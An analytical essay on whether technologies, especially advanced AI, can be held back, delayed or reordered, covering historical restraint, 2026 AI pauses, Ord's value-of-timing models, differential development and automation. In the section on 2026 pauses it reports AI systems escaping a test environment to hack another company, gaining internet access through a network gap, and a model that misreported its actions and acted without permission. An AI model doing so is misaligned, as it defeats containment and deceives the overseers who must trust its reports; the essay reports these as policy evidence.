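
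### What the list leaves out, and what it lets in

Maas suspects that his survey underestimates restraint. People remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed, while proposals that nobody pursued leave little or no record. Restraint can also be overlooked when people assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Maas notes that this was sometimes true, but that other technologies were abandoned because of infighting, diplomatic bargaining, public pressure or real concern about the risks.

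The list also looks stronger than it is because Maas searched for cases of restraint, and his total doesn't show how often people held back when tempted. Holding back from 160 technologies would be normal if people had faced 200 tempting ones, but a rare exception if they had faced 20,000. His conclusion that the record is better than one would expect from the interests involved therefore remains mostly a judgement about individual cases.

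Some of those judgements are doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to a taste for touring and to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine. But early batteries also gave a short range, and battery energy density has risen about fivefold since 1990, so fashion is unlikely to have mattered more than the batteries. Many cases also concern only one or two countries, and stopping a project in one country may barely delay the technology if others continue.

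Even when a technology really was held back, the cause can be disputed. Verfassungsblog credits treaties with ending the American weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War, but American aircraft stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, five years before the treaty that banned hostile weather modification. Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology* describes research by Zahar Koretsky, who emphasises a sustained public outcry that led the government to withdraw its money. By 2000 the government was spending barely a million a year on cloud seeding. Small projects to prevent drought continued, so the technology was not completely abandoned.

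Anyone who wants to repeat a success needs to know which of these explanations is correct. Diplomats should draft more treaties if treaties ended weather warfare, but if public anger ended it, the first step is to tell the public about the programme.

### Why AI is a harder case

In Maas's view, rivals found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way. It also helped when a single institution controlled the work or when the public disliked it. He thought in 2022 that these conditions were absent or weaker for AI, and that AI also lacked many of the features that have made it possible to ban weapons by agreement.

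His first point has since become stronger, because each generation of AI models brings in revenue that helps pay for the next, whereas an unfinished nuclear aircraft earns nothing. But public dislike may have grown. In September 2026 Florida, which was already suing OpenAI, asked a court to bar anyone from developing new AI models without additional safeguards, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports.

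Early funding and hardware for AI favoured systems that followed explicit rules, which may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's models, by decades. Nobody was trying to slow neural networks down. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Maas suggests that redirecting hardware investment could be a way to influence AI again, this time deliberately.

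The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects more generally that Barnett and colleagues assume humanity will go on acting as it does now, as a crowd of competitors. He agrees that humanity is not very coordinated today, but he thinks it is becoming more so, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose its path. He expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build AI that makes human labour worthless.

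Kulveit is right that the capacity to coordinate isn't fixed. Inspections of rivals' nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after governments wrote the treaty and trained inspectors. But coordination can also decline. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, and the United States left the agreement 30 years later. Kulveit's long-run trend towards more coordination may be real, but it would have to move faster than AI development to matter here.

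### Pauses and withdrawals in 2026

AI companies and the American government held back advanced systems several times in 2026:

| When | Who decided | What stopped | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June | US Commerce Department | Access to Anthropic's two most advanced models | Access returned on 1 July |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of models intended for release | Training resumed after two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
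| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Work resumed on 1 October |
| Late September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | Anthropic planned to start in January |

In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A government can evidently take an AI system off the market very quickly. But Anthropic still had the models and could offer them again 19 days later. It is much harder to say whether a government would make its own companies permanently give up a capability while foreign rivals kept working on it, and this episode provides little evidence either way.

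OpenAI's August pause followed two warnings. One of its systems had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused development over safety. This earlier promise may therefore have influenced the decision to pause. But a company can rewrite such a promise, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting this one.

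OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that slowing down brought great cost and delays to research, and estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as whatever it monitors. Not all of OpenAI's competitors slowed down with it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts the pause with Meta's acceleration.

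In September a model in training used a gap in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped its most advanced work for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had added further safeguards by the time the work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training, and accepted that this would slow its releases.

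OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was less clearly a sacrifice than it appears. The model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without permission, so customers might not have wanted it. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business. The company also hoped to train later models from the same base. It was withholding a faulty version of a product it still intended to sell, which any careful manufacturer might do even without concern for the wider world.

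Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because no particular incident led to it. The company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors showed no sign of punishing the company for waiting, though many things move the price of a newly listed share.

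### How long can one side wait?

Amodei's figures imply a rough limit on what a single company can achieve by pausing. If the leading company is three months ahead and pauses for six weeks while its rivals continue at their usual pace, it delays the first completion of a given system by six weeks. If it pauses for a year, the delay is only three months, because a rival gets there first. A company that is behind can't cause any delay by pausing unless its rivals slow down in response. By the same reasoning, if all the American companies paused together, they could gain about six to 12 months before Chinese companies caught up.

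These limits assume that rivals ignore the pause, but rivals may also slow down when a competitor does. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Zvi proposed a strategy of refraining until the other side builds: Anthropic would hold back its own next large models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. Anthropic did delay training in November, but it described this as holding itself to a higher standard, so the delay can't be counted as a response to OpenAI's restraint.

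The companies have also asked for rules that would change their incentives to go ahead. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that they signed a joint letter urging governments to help develop tools that could slow automated AI development. In a policy statement, OpenAI backs international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. On 30 November it proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not lose business to careless ones. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), OpenAI said it would be better to give up superintelligent AI than to risk losing control of humanity's future.

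Of these, only the last statement raises the possibility of abandonment, and nobody has acted on it yet. Every pause in 2026 ended, or was due to end, with more training. The companies have shown that they can tolerate delays of weeks, but nobody has yet tested whether one would forgo a profitable capability for years while a competitor sold it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, but he considers stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would then build advanced AI first, and he believes that careful companies can build it safely. He would instead slow down and block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

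Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. In the two-state table, this means trying for the 3 before settling for the 1.

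## Can the timing, order or form of an expected change be altered?

Even if rivals will eventually build a technology, a delay can give people years to prepare for it. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of arriving each year. Its chance of arriving within 20 years is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If governments halve the yearly chance to 5%, the 20-year figure falls to 64% and the average wait doubles from 10 years to 20. Over a century, though, the chance is above 99% either way, so halving the yearly chance would probably delay the technology but barely change whether it eventually arrives.

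They also have to keep up the effort. If the yearly chance returns to 10% after ten years at 5%, the average wait is about 14 years, so a decade of restraint delays the change by only about four years on average.

An outcome can remain uncertain however long we wait. If a technology's yearly chance of arriving halved every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, it would have only a 19% chance of ever arriving. But Bostrom has conjectured that unless research effectively stops, people will obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg points out that this "technology completion conjecture" is compatible with a great deal of path dependence in the meantime. For example, Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and the workshops of his day could probably have made the parts, but it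 took until 1991 for engineers to build most of it.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks nobody can prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) but wants to delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It proposes slowing research, making AI laboratories more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Spreading power would change who controls the technology as well as when it arrives.

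### What is a year worth?

Whether an earlier or later date is better depends on what the change does to everything that follows. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, pictures the future as a curve. Its height at any moment is how much value humanity is producing per year, which for a utilitarian would be happiness minus suffering. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. (The method assumes that value can be added up across time, and it ignores any part of morality that isn't about value, such as unbreakable rules.)

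He describes four simple ways to change the curve. Write *P* for the value of a year now, *F* for the value of a year at the end, *A* for the average and *T* for the number of years humanity has left:

| Change | What happens | Value if the end date is fixed | Value if the end date moves too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advancement | Every later stage arrives *t* years early | (F − P) × t | −P × t |
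| Speed-up | Everything happens *g* times as fast from now on | (F − A) × (1 − 1/g) × T | −A × (1 − 1/g) × T |
| Gain | Every year becomes better by a fixed amount *d* | d × T | |
| Enhancement | Every year becomes *k* times as good | (k − 1) × A × T | |

The formulas for an advancement come from splitting the future into pieces. Call the coming year *a*, the rest of the future up to the end date *b*, and one extra year beyond the end date *c*. Without any change, humanity gets *a* + *b*. If progress jumps a year ahead, humanity skips *a*. When the end date is fixed, it gets *b* + *c*, so the difference is

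(b + c) − (a + b) = c − a

The difference is *c* − *a*, or about F − P, because *a* is a year at the present level and *c* is a year at the final level. If the end date also comes a year closer, humanity gets only *b*, and the difference is −*a*, or about −P.

If a year is worth 1 now and 3 at the end, bringing progress forward by a year adds 2 when the end date is fixed and subtracts 1 when the end also comes a year earlier. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps getting better, because the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

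The end date would be fixed if humanity lasted until the Sun burned out or an asteroid struck. It would move if people were going to destroy themselves with some future invention, because faster progress would bring that invention forward too. If *q* is the chance that the end date is fixed, the average value of gaining a year is

q × (F − P) − (1 − q) × P = q × F − P

With the numbers above, gaining a year is worthwhile if *q* is more than one third. If final years were ten times as good as present ones, a 10% chance would be enough. Ord argues that the usual case for faster progress depends on which ending is more likely, and that economists hardly ever mention this. He doesn't try to settle the question himself.

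A delay reverses the signs, so delaying everything by a year loses 2 or gains 1. In practice, each year also exposes humanity to whatever could already end civilisation. Jumping ahead a year would therefore be worth more than the value given by the formula if it let humanity skip that year's risk.

People who want to delay AI mostly do so because they think extra time for safety research would make humanity more likely to survive, not because they want to shift the whole curve. In Ord's framework, a better chance of survival can matter far more than the lost time. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, most of those years at a high level, advancing progress by a year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near future. Someone who accepts this should agree to a year's delay if it raises the chance of survival by even slightly more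 than one in a million.

That result comes from counting everyone who might ever live. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Roughly 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence would either cure ageing and disease or kill everyone, waiting another year makes sense for people alive today only if it lowers the chance of disaster by something like three-quarters of a percentage point, which is thousands of times more than one in a million.

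Bostrom's models suggest that existing people should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan was to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully using it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract, which is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Pausing at that point lets researchers study the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like. In the online version of his paper, Bostrom warns that he left out the case for minimising risk to humanity as a whole, which anyone deciding on the best date overall would have to consider.

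### When a speed-up is only a head start

A speed-up can be worth much more than an advancement, because its effect keeps growing. Suppose humanity has 10,000 years left, with a fixed end date, and value rises steadily from 1 to 3, for an average of 2. Making all progress 1% faster from now on is worth

(3 − 2) × (1 − 1/1.01) × 10,000 = 99

But if somebody else would have caused the same speed-up a century later, the two histories run at the same pace from then on. In 100 years at the faster pace, humanity makes 101 years' worth of progress, so the first actor has put humanity only about a year ahead, and the contribution is worth about 2 rather than 99.

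Ord thinks the main problem for anyone hoping to speed up history is that any possible speed-up is probably *overdetermined*, meaning that several independent causes would each be enough to bring it about. Farming, for instance, began separately in at least five parts of the world, so the first people to farm probably only made it arrive earlier. Historians are less sure that the Industrial Revolution would have happened elsewhere if it hadn't started when and how it did. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, so some speed-ups may depend on particular people.

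Gains have the same problem when someone else would have made the discovery later, as with the chemist's vaccine. Saving something irreplaceable from destruction is different because nobody can do it later.

### Protection before danger

All this concerns changing the timing of everything at once. If people can speed up some technologies and not others, they can change the order of events, which Ord accepts could greatly affect how long humanity lasts. He adds that if advancing all progress would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, advancing the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything.

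*Differential technological development* means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, to change the order in which they arrive. Bostrom, who coined the term, explained it in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought a technology with large commercial potential probably can't be prevented while there are many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. People have more power over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order, than over whether they arrive. Bostrom wanted vaccines and antiviral drugs to come before biological weapons, and defences against self-copying machines to come before many groups could build them.

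He also argued for developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, the ability to build almost anything atom by atom. A superintelligence could help people control nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it comes first, and a safe superintelligence would cut the danger from nanotechnology to 1%. Humanity's chance of surviving both is

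- superintelligence first: 0.90 × 0.99 = 89%
- nanotechnology first: 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%

People end up with the same two technologies either way. But the comparison assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If developing nanotechnology first gave safety researchers enough time to cut the risk from superintelligence to 1%, both orders would give 89%.

Sandberg traces the general idea back to the followers of Mo Zi, who taught siege defence to Chinese cities more than two thousand years ago, hoping to make conquest impractical. He distinguishes between technologies that make a dangerous technology itself safer, those that protect people from it, such as seat belts, and less harmful substitutes for it. He also imagines histories in which technologies arrived in a better order. Chinese doctors were inoculating people against smallpox by 1549, and perhaps centuries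 earlier, and he sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, far fewer people in the Americas might have died of European diseases.

Speeding up a useful technology takes less agreement than holding back a harmful one, because only one capable organisation needs to go ahead. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of paying for a new vaccine, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. Holding back a technology requires every organisation that could develop it to refrain. In 1996 the United States Congress barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos, but private donors and state governments paid for much of it.

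This strategy requires knowing which technologies are protective, and people have misjudged technologies' effects before. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks the strategy works best for a technology that acts directly on a known problem. For example, researchers know that a powerful quantum computer would break nearly all current encryption, so they are developing replacements before one exists. The effects of general-purpose technologies are much harder to predict. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) concludes more cautiously that it is "sometimes" possible both to foresee a technology's effects and to change its timing.

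### How solar power became cheap

Solar power is the usual example of a technology that people deliberately brought forward. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in a lecture published as Le Grand Continent's *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024), says that around the late 1990s renewable technologies were 20 times as expensive as fossil fuels for producing electricity. They are now cheaper. He attributes the change to regulation, subsidies for green innovation, pressure from society, and what manufacturers learned by making more of the equipment.

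The learning follows a fairly regular pattern. Sandberg gives the rule that the price of a solar module falls by about 20% each time total shipments double. World solar capacity grew from roughly 1 gigawatt in 2000 to roughly 2,000 in 2024, or about 11 doublings. At 20% each, that would cut the price to about a twelfth of its starting level (0.8¹¹).

Under this rule, the price of solar panels depends on how many people have bought so far, not on the date, so buying more panels sooner makes them cheap sooner. But early buyers have to pay more than the electricity is worth, and few will do that without help. A German law of 2000 guaranteed solar producers a price far above the market rate for 20 years, and Chinese manufacturers later expanded enormously to serve subsidised markets like Germany's. Solar capacity grew by about 37% a year between 2000 and 2024. If it had grown by 25% a year, it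 would have taken until 2034 to reach the same capacity and the same fall in price.

Nobody knows what the growth rate would have been without the policies. The 20% rule may also overstate how much buying more panels lowers their price, because lower prices themselves lead people to buy more. If engineers would have cut costs anyway, subsidies brought the date forward by less than this calculation suggests.

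Solar power also shows how long a change of order can take. In 2024, after two centuries of burning coal on an industrial scale, the world got about a third of its electricity from renewables of all kinds and about 7% from solar. The substitute is therefore arriving in time to limit the damage but not to prevent it. Drago calls energy one of the most profound examples of differential development in history, and says renewables now provide close to half of all electricity, though that is closer to their share of generating capacity. *The low-carbon risk society* lists 12 ways in which solar power reduces some risks while creating or moving others.

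Crash programmes can make a technology arrive sooner. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon landings each brought their technology forward by a decade or more. But both took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget, and governments paid because they feared a rival. It would be hard to raise that much money for a universal vaccine.

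### Prices and the direction of invention

Governments can also influence which inventions people work on without choosing any of them. Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied car industry patents from 80 countries over several decades. They separated "clean" patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, from "dirty" ones, for internal combustion engines. Fuel prices differ between countries, partly because governments tax fuel differently. Companies whose markets had higher fuel prices patented more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones.

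The companies also tended to stay with the kind of technology they had worked on before, whether clean technology or engines. A temporary push toward clean technology could therefore keep having an effect after it ended, but one that begins when the dirty technology is already far ahead will have to be much stronger.

This is some of the best evidence that people can steer invention, since it compares many companies under different conditions rather than describing a single success. But it covers patents, and a company may patent an electric motor it never sells. It also covers two technologies that do the same job. A petrol tax makes electric cars more attractive because drivers can switch to them, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for a technology with no substitute.

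### Can anyone speed up only the safe half?

Protective and dangerous technologies often depend on the same knowledge, so it may be impossible to speed up one without the other. For example, a program that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on AI for defence may also advance offensive abilities, sometimes in ways that are hard to predict.

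Suppose a dangerous technology is due in 2040 and the protection against it in 2045, leaving people exposed for five years. A research project brings the protection forward by four years, to 2041, but its results also bring the danger forward by three, to 2037. People are now exposed for four years instead of five, and the exposure starts sooner. If the project had brought both forward by four years, the gap would still have been five years, and the researchers would have tried to change the order but achieved only what Ord calls an advancement.

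The objection is therefore strongest when nearly all of the benefit spills over, but it doesn't show that this usually happens. Drago remarks that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields, and seat belts didn't make cars faster. For AI, the amount of spillover probably varies by project. Better methods of checking what a system intends to do seem less useful to an attacker than a better way of finding software flaws, although anything that makes AI more reliable also makes companies more willing to build and sell it.

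Even when attackers and defenders need the same tool, defenders may be able to get it first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving the people who defend computer systems earlier or better access to AI. It pairs offensive skills with similar defensive ones, such as gathering intelligence on a target and monitoring one's own network for threats. Defenders could use a few months' lead to find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. How much they gain depends on how quickly they install the repairs and how long others lack access to the tool.

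Career incentives also influence which advances come first. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that people who discover a new way to attack an AI system get credit for a basic insight, while a defence looks like a temporary patch that the next attack will defeat. This gives ambitious young researchers a reason to work on attacks. Journals, conferences and funders could change these incentives fairly easily, though nobody has measured how much sooner good defences would arrive if they did.

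### Who builds it, and on what terms

Two countries could get the same technology in the same year and still differ in how it is designed, who gets it first, how many others have it and what people are allowed to do with it.

A technology's design can matter a great deal even when its main capability stays the same. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without a code from using the weapons. The bombs were as destructive as before, but harder to steal or misuse. The armed forces resented the locks, were slow to adopt them and may have set some of the codes to a row of zeros. Sandberg takes this as support for an engineers' rule that security should be built in from the start. Once a design is finished and thousands of people have learned to use it, safety features are harder to add and easier to evade.

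Bostrom thought that a development that helps attack and defence equally could still be good if responsible countries made it first. Most governments consider themselves responsible, so this argument can encourage a race as easily as prevent one.

The right number of AI builders is also unclear. The AI Futures Project wants to spread power among more companies and countries, and Drago wants cheap models that small groups can run on their own machines. Both would make it harder for one company or government to dominate everyone else. But if each builder has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 2% with one builder and about 18% with ten. Adding builders would make sense only if it reduced the danger from concentrated power by more than it raised the danger from accidents, or if rules made each builder more careful.

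Rules can change how people use a technology without removing it. In 2006 the United States stopped banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. Determined gamblers found ways round the rule, but it kept a large American market from developing. For AI, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* uses a mathematical model of a race in which developers can go faster by ignoring safety. In the model, penalties that slowed unsafe developers generally reduced unsafe behaviour, even when the penalties were not very efficient. Very efficient penalties could do harm by discouraging fast, low-risk work. Such rules could work if developers respond to incentives as the model assumes, but real developers can also hide what they are doing or move abroad.

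### Machines that assist workers or replace them

Mechanize and Drago disagree mainly about the form of the change. Barnett and colleagues call the choice between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them "a false choice". They give the example of cleaning rooms. If cleaners had better vacuums or robotic arms, a person would still have to be in every room, but a thousand robots that do the whole job could clean a thousand rooms at once without any cleaners. They accept that AI will only assist people until its abilities improve.

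Suppose a cleaner costs $30 an hour and can clean three rooms an hour with good tools, which is $10 a room. A robot cleans one room an hour and costs $40 an hour, but its cost halves every four years, so it matches the cleaner after eight years. If somebody invents tools that let the cleaner do six rooms an hour, the cleaner's cost per room falls to $5 and the robot needs 12 years to match it. Doubling the cleaner's productivity therefore postpones replacement by four years. Further inventions could postpone it again, but one person can only walk through so many rooms in an hour.

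Drago thinks assistive tools could improve faster than this allows. There are many more individual workers than companies, so makers of tools for workers would have more customers, get feedback sooner and benefit from the kind of learning that made solar panels cheap. Workers threatened with replacement would also be eager to buy the tools. He suggests AI models that each serve one person and learn from that person's knowledge and judgement, as well as very capable systems for narrow fields, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. His company is developing the personal models.

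He also argues that timing could affect the result, because workers can pay for such tools only while they have wages. If automation takes many jobs first, the market for these tools may shrink before the tools have had a chance to improve. Aghion and colleagues found the same path dependence among carmakers, but he supports it here only with an argument.

Neither side has shown which kind of AI will be cheaper in the long run. Barnett and colleagues' example supports their view for jobs where a machine can do everything a person does and the customer doesn't care who does it, but some people may prefer a human teacher or carer even at a higher price. The large number of customers Drago points to may not be enough either, since one company that replaces 10,000 employees can spend more on AI than all of those employees could.

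Acemoglu offers evidence that the effect of machines on workers has varied. Henry Ford's factories automated many tasks but also created new ones in maintenance, engineering and clerical work, and employment in the car industry boomed. From about 1980, he argues, American companies automated more and created fewer new tasks. In his work with Pascual Restrepo, the groups of workers who lost the most tasks to machines did worst between 1980 and 2016. Automation accounted for some 60–70% of the changes in wage inequality, and real earnings fell for about half of the groups. Sweden had access to the same technologies, but its wage inequality fell during part of that period.

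He attributes the difference largely to power and ideas. American unions were losing strength, managers had come to see cutting labour costs as their duty to shareholders, and much of the technology industry was trying to build machines that imitate people. Other engineers, including Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had tried to build machines that were useful to people.

These machines still left many tasks to humans. New tasks help workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than a machine, and a machine that could do any job could do the new tasks too. Acemoglu's evidence is therefore a better guide to the period before full automation, which may last years or decades, than to the period after it.

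Even full automation would leave open who benefits. Medieval windmills raised productivity more than tenfold in some tasks, but lords and senior clergy controlled the mills and kept the gains. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years at about one in three. Mechanize replies that governments already redistribute income on a massive scale and that most people would end up far richer than today. If so, that will be because of taxes, welfare and who owns the machines, which people can change even if they can't change what the machines can do.

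| Lever | What it can change | Evidence that it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash research programmes | When a technology arrives | Good for the atomic bomb and the moon landings, but few projects get such budgets |
| Subsidies for early buyers | When a substitute becomes cheap | Good for solar power, though the number of years gained is uncertain |
| Taxes and prices | Which inventions companies pursue | Good for cars, where a substitute existed |
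| Pauses by developers | When a system is finished | AI companies have managed weeks; longer pauses are untested |
| Early access for defenders | Whether protection spreads before attacks | Plausible, with little measurement so far |
| Built-in safety features | How much harm a technology does | Good for cars, mixed for nuclear weapons |
| Limits on who may build | How concentrated power is, and how likely accidents are | Mostly theory, and the two aims conflict |
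| Penalties for unsafe work | How careful developers are | Mathematical models |
| Unions, taxes and welfare | Who gains from automation | Good historical evidence, but from machines that still needed workers |
| AI tools for workers | How long people can compete with machines | Weak; mostly arguments by people with a stake in the result |

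## Do such changes last, and can their effects be foreseen?

When a government makes a technology safer, the change may disappear within a generation. A later government may repeal the rules, a new technology may make them irrelevant, or companies might have adopted the same safeguards by then anyway. In each case the effect *washes out*, meaning it fades until the world is as it would have been without the action.

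How much a fading effect is worth depends on how fast it fades. Suppose an action improves the world by one unit and the improvement has a half-life of *h* years, so that half of it is left after *h* years and a quarter after 2*h*. Adding up what is left at every future moment (the area under the curve, in Ord's picture) gives

total = h / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × h

With a half-life of 10 years, the improvement is worth about 14 unit-years, the same as one unit lasting 14 years. With a half-life of 100 years, it is worth about 144 unit-years. In the 10-year case, 97% of the value arrives in the first 50 years, and only a thousandth of the improvement remains after a century.

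The same formula covers effects that end suddenly. If a law's chance of repeal is *r* each year, it lasts 1/*r* years on average. A half-life of ten years corresponds to a yearly chance of about 7%.

People rarely know an effect's half-life, and this uncertainty greatly affects estimates of its value. If the half-life is equally likely to be 10 years or 1,000 years, the effect's average value is about 729 unit-years, and 99% of that comes from the 1,000-year case. Two people can therefore agree that an effect will probably fade within decades but disagree widely about its value, because they assign different probabilities to its lasting much longer.

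### Significance, persistence and contingency

An effect can also last a very long time without the person who caused it having made much difference. MacAskill and colleagues separate these questions by dividing the value of an action into three factors. Take some feature of the world that the action brings about, such as a law. Its *persistence* is how long it lasts, given the action. Its *contingency* is the share of that time for which it would not otherwise have existed. Its *significance* is the average value it adds per year during that extra time. Then

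value of the action = significance × persistence × contingency

Suppose a law is worth 5 units a year and lasts for 100 years. If nobody else would have passed it, its contingency is 1 and passing it is worth 500 units. If a later government would have passed the same law 20 years later, its contingency is 0.2 and passing it now is worth 100 units.

Inventions often combine great persistence with low contingency. Smelters still make aluminium by the process Hall discovered, but Héroult found it in the same year, so Hall made very little difference to its long history. Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance*, illustrates a different trade-off with a city choosing between snow sculptures, which are prettier, and stone ones, which last longer.

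When the outcome is uncertain, multiplying the averages of each factor can give the wrong answer. Suppose a reform is worth one unit a year and is equally likely to last 1,000 years but be one that others would have introduced at once, or to last ten years and depend entirely on the reformer. The reformer adds nothing in the first case and 10 units in the second, for an average of 5. But the average persistence is 505 years and the average contingency is 0.5, and multiplying them gives 252.5. This mistake is easy to make about technology, because the technologies that last longest are often ones that somebody else would have introduced.

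### How long must an effect last?

*Longtermism* is the view that what we should do now depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very long-run future. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, tests this view against the worry that long-run effects are too hard to predict. He compares spending $1 million on public health work in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it on research that slightly raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years.

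If the research makes the difference, its effect lasts until some later event makes it irrelevant. Civilisation might destroy itself anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere, so the universe would have contained a civilisation either way. Tarsney calls these *exogenous nullifying events*. If they happen at a rate of *r* per year, the chance that the effect survives for *t* years is e^(−rt), so *r* plays the same role as the yearly chance of repeal.

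He chooses most of the other numbers to be unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If people never settle other stars, each later year of civilisation is worth 6 billion healthy years, or 600,000 times what the public health work provides. The research is therefore worth about

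2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 600,000 / r = 0.000000012 / r

times as much as the public health work. It comes out ahead only if *r* is below 0.000000012, or one nullifying event every 83 million years.

If people begin to settle other stars in a thousand years, and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, the population grows roughly with the cube of time. The research then comes out ahead if *r* is below 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years:

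| Average time between nullifying events | Value of the research if people stay near the Sun | Value if people settle other stars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

Here the value of the public health work is set at 1. The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Suppose $1 million could raise the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the Solar System came to hold 100 times as much value as today. Then the research would be worth more than the public health work even if people stayed near the Sun and a nullifying event happened every 170 years.

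Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to rule out the favourable cases. If there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars and, given that, a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events are a million years apart, this possibility alone makes the research worth 47 times as much as the public health work. But that advantage depends on a one-in-a-million future, on top of the minuscule chance that the money makes any difference. Tarsney accepts that anyone unwilling to stake everything on such tiny probabilities has a reason to resist the conclusion.

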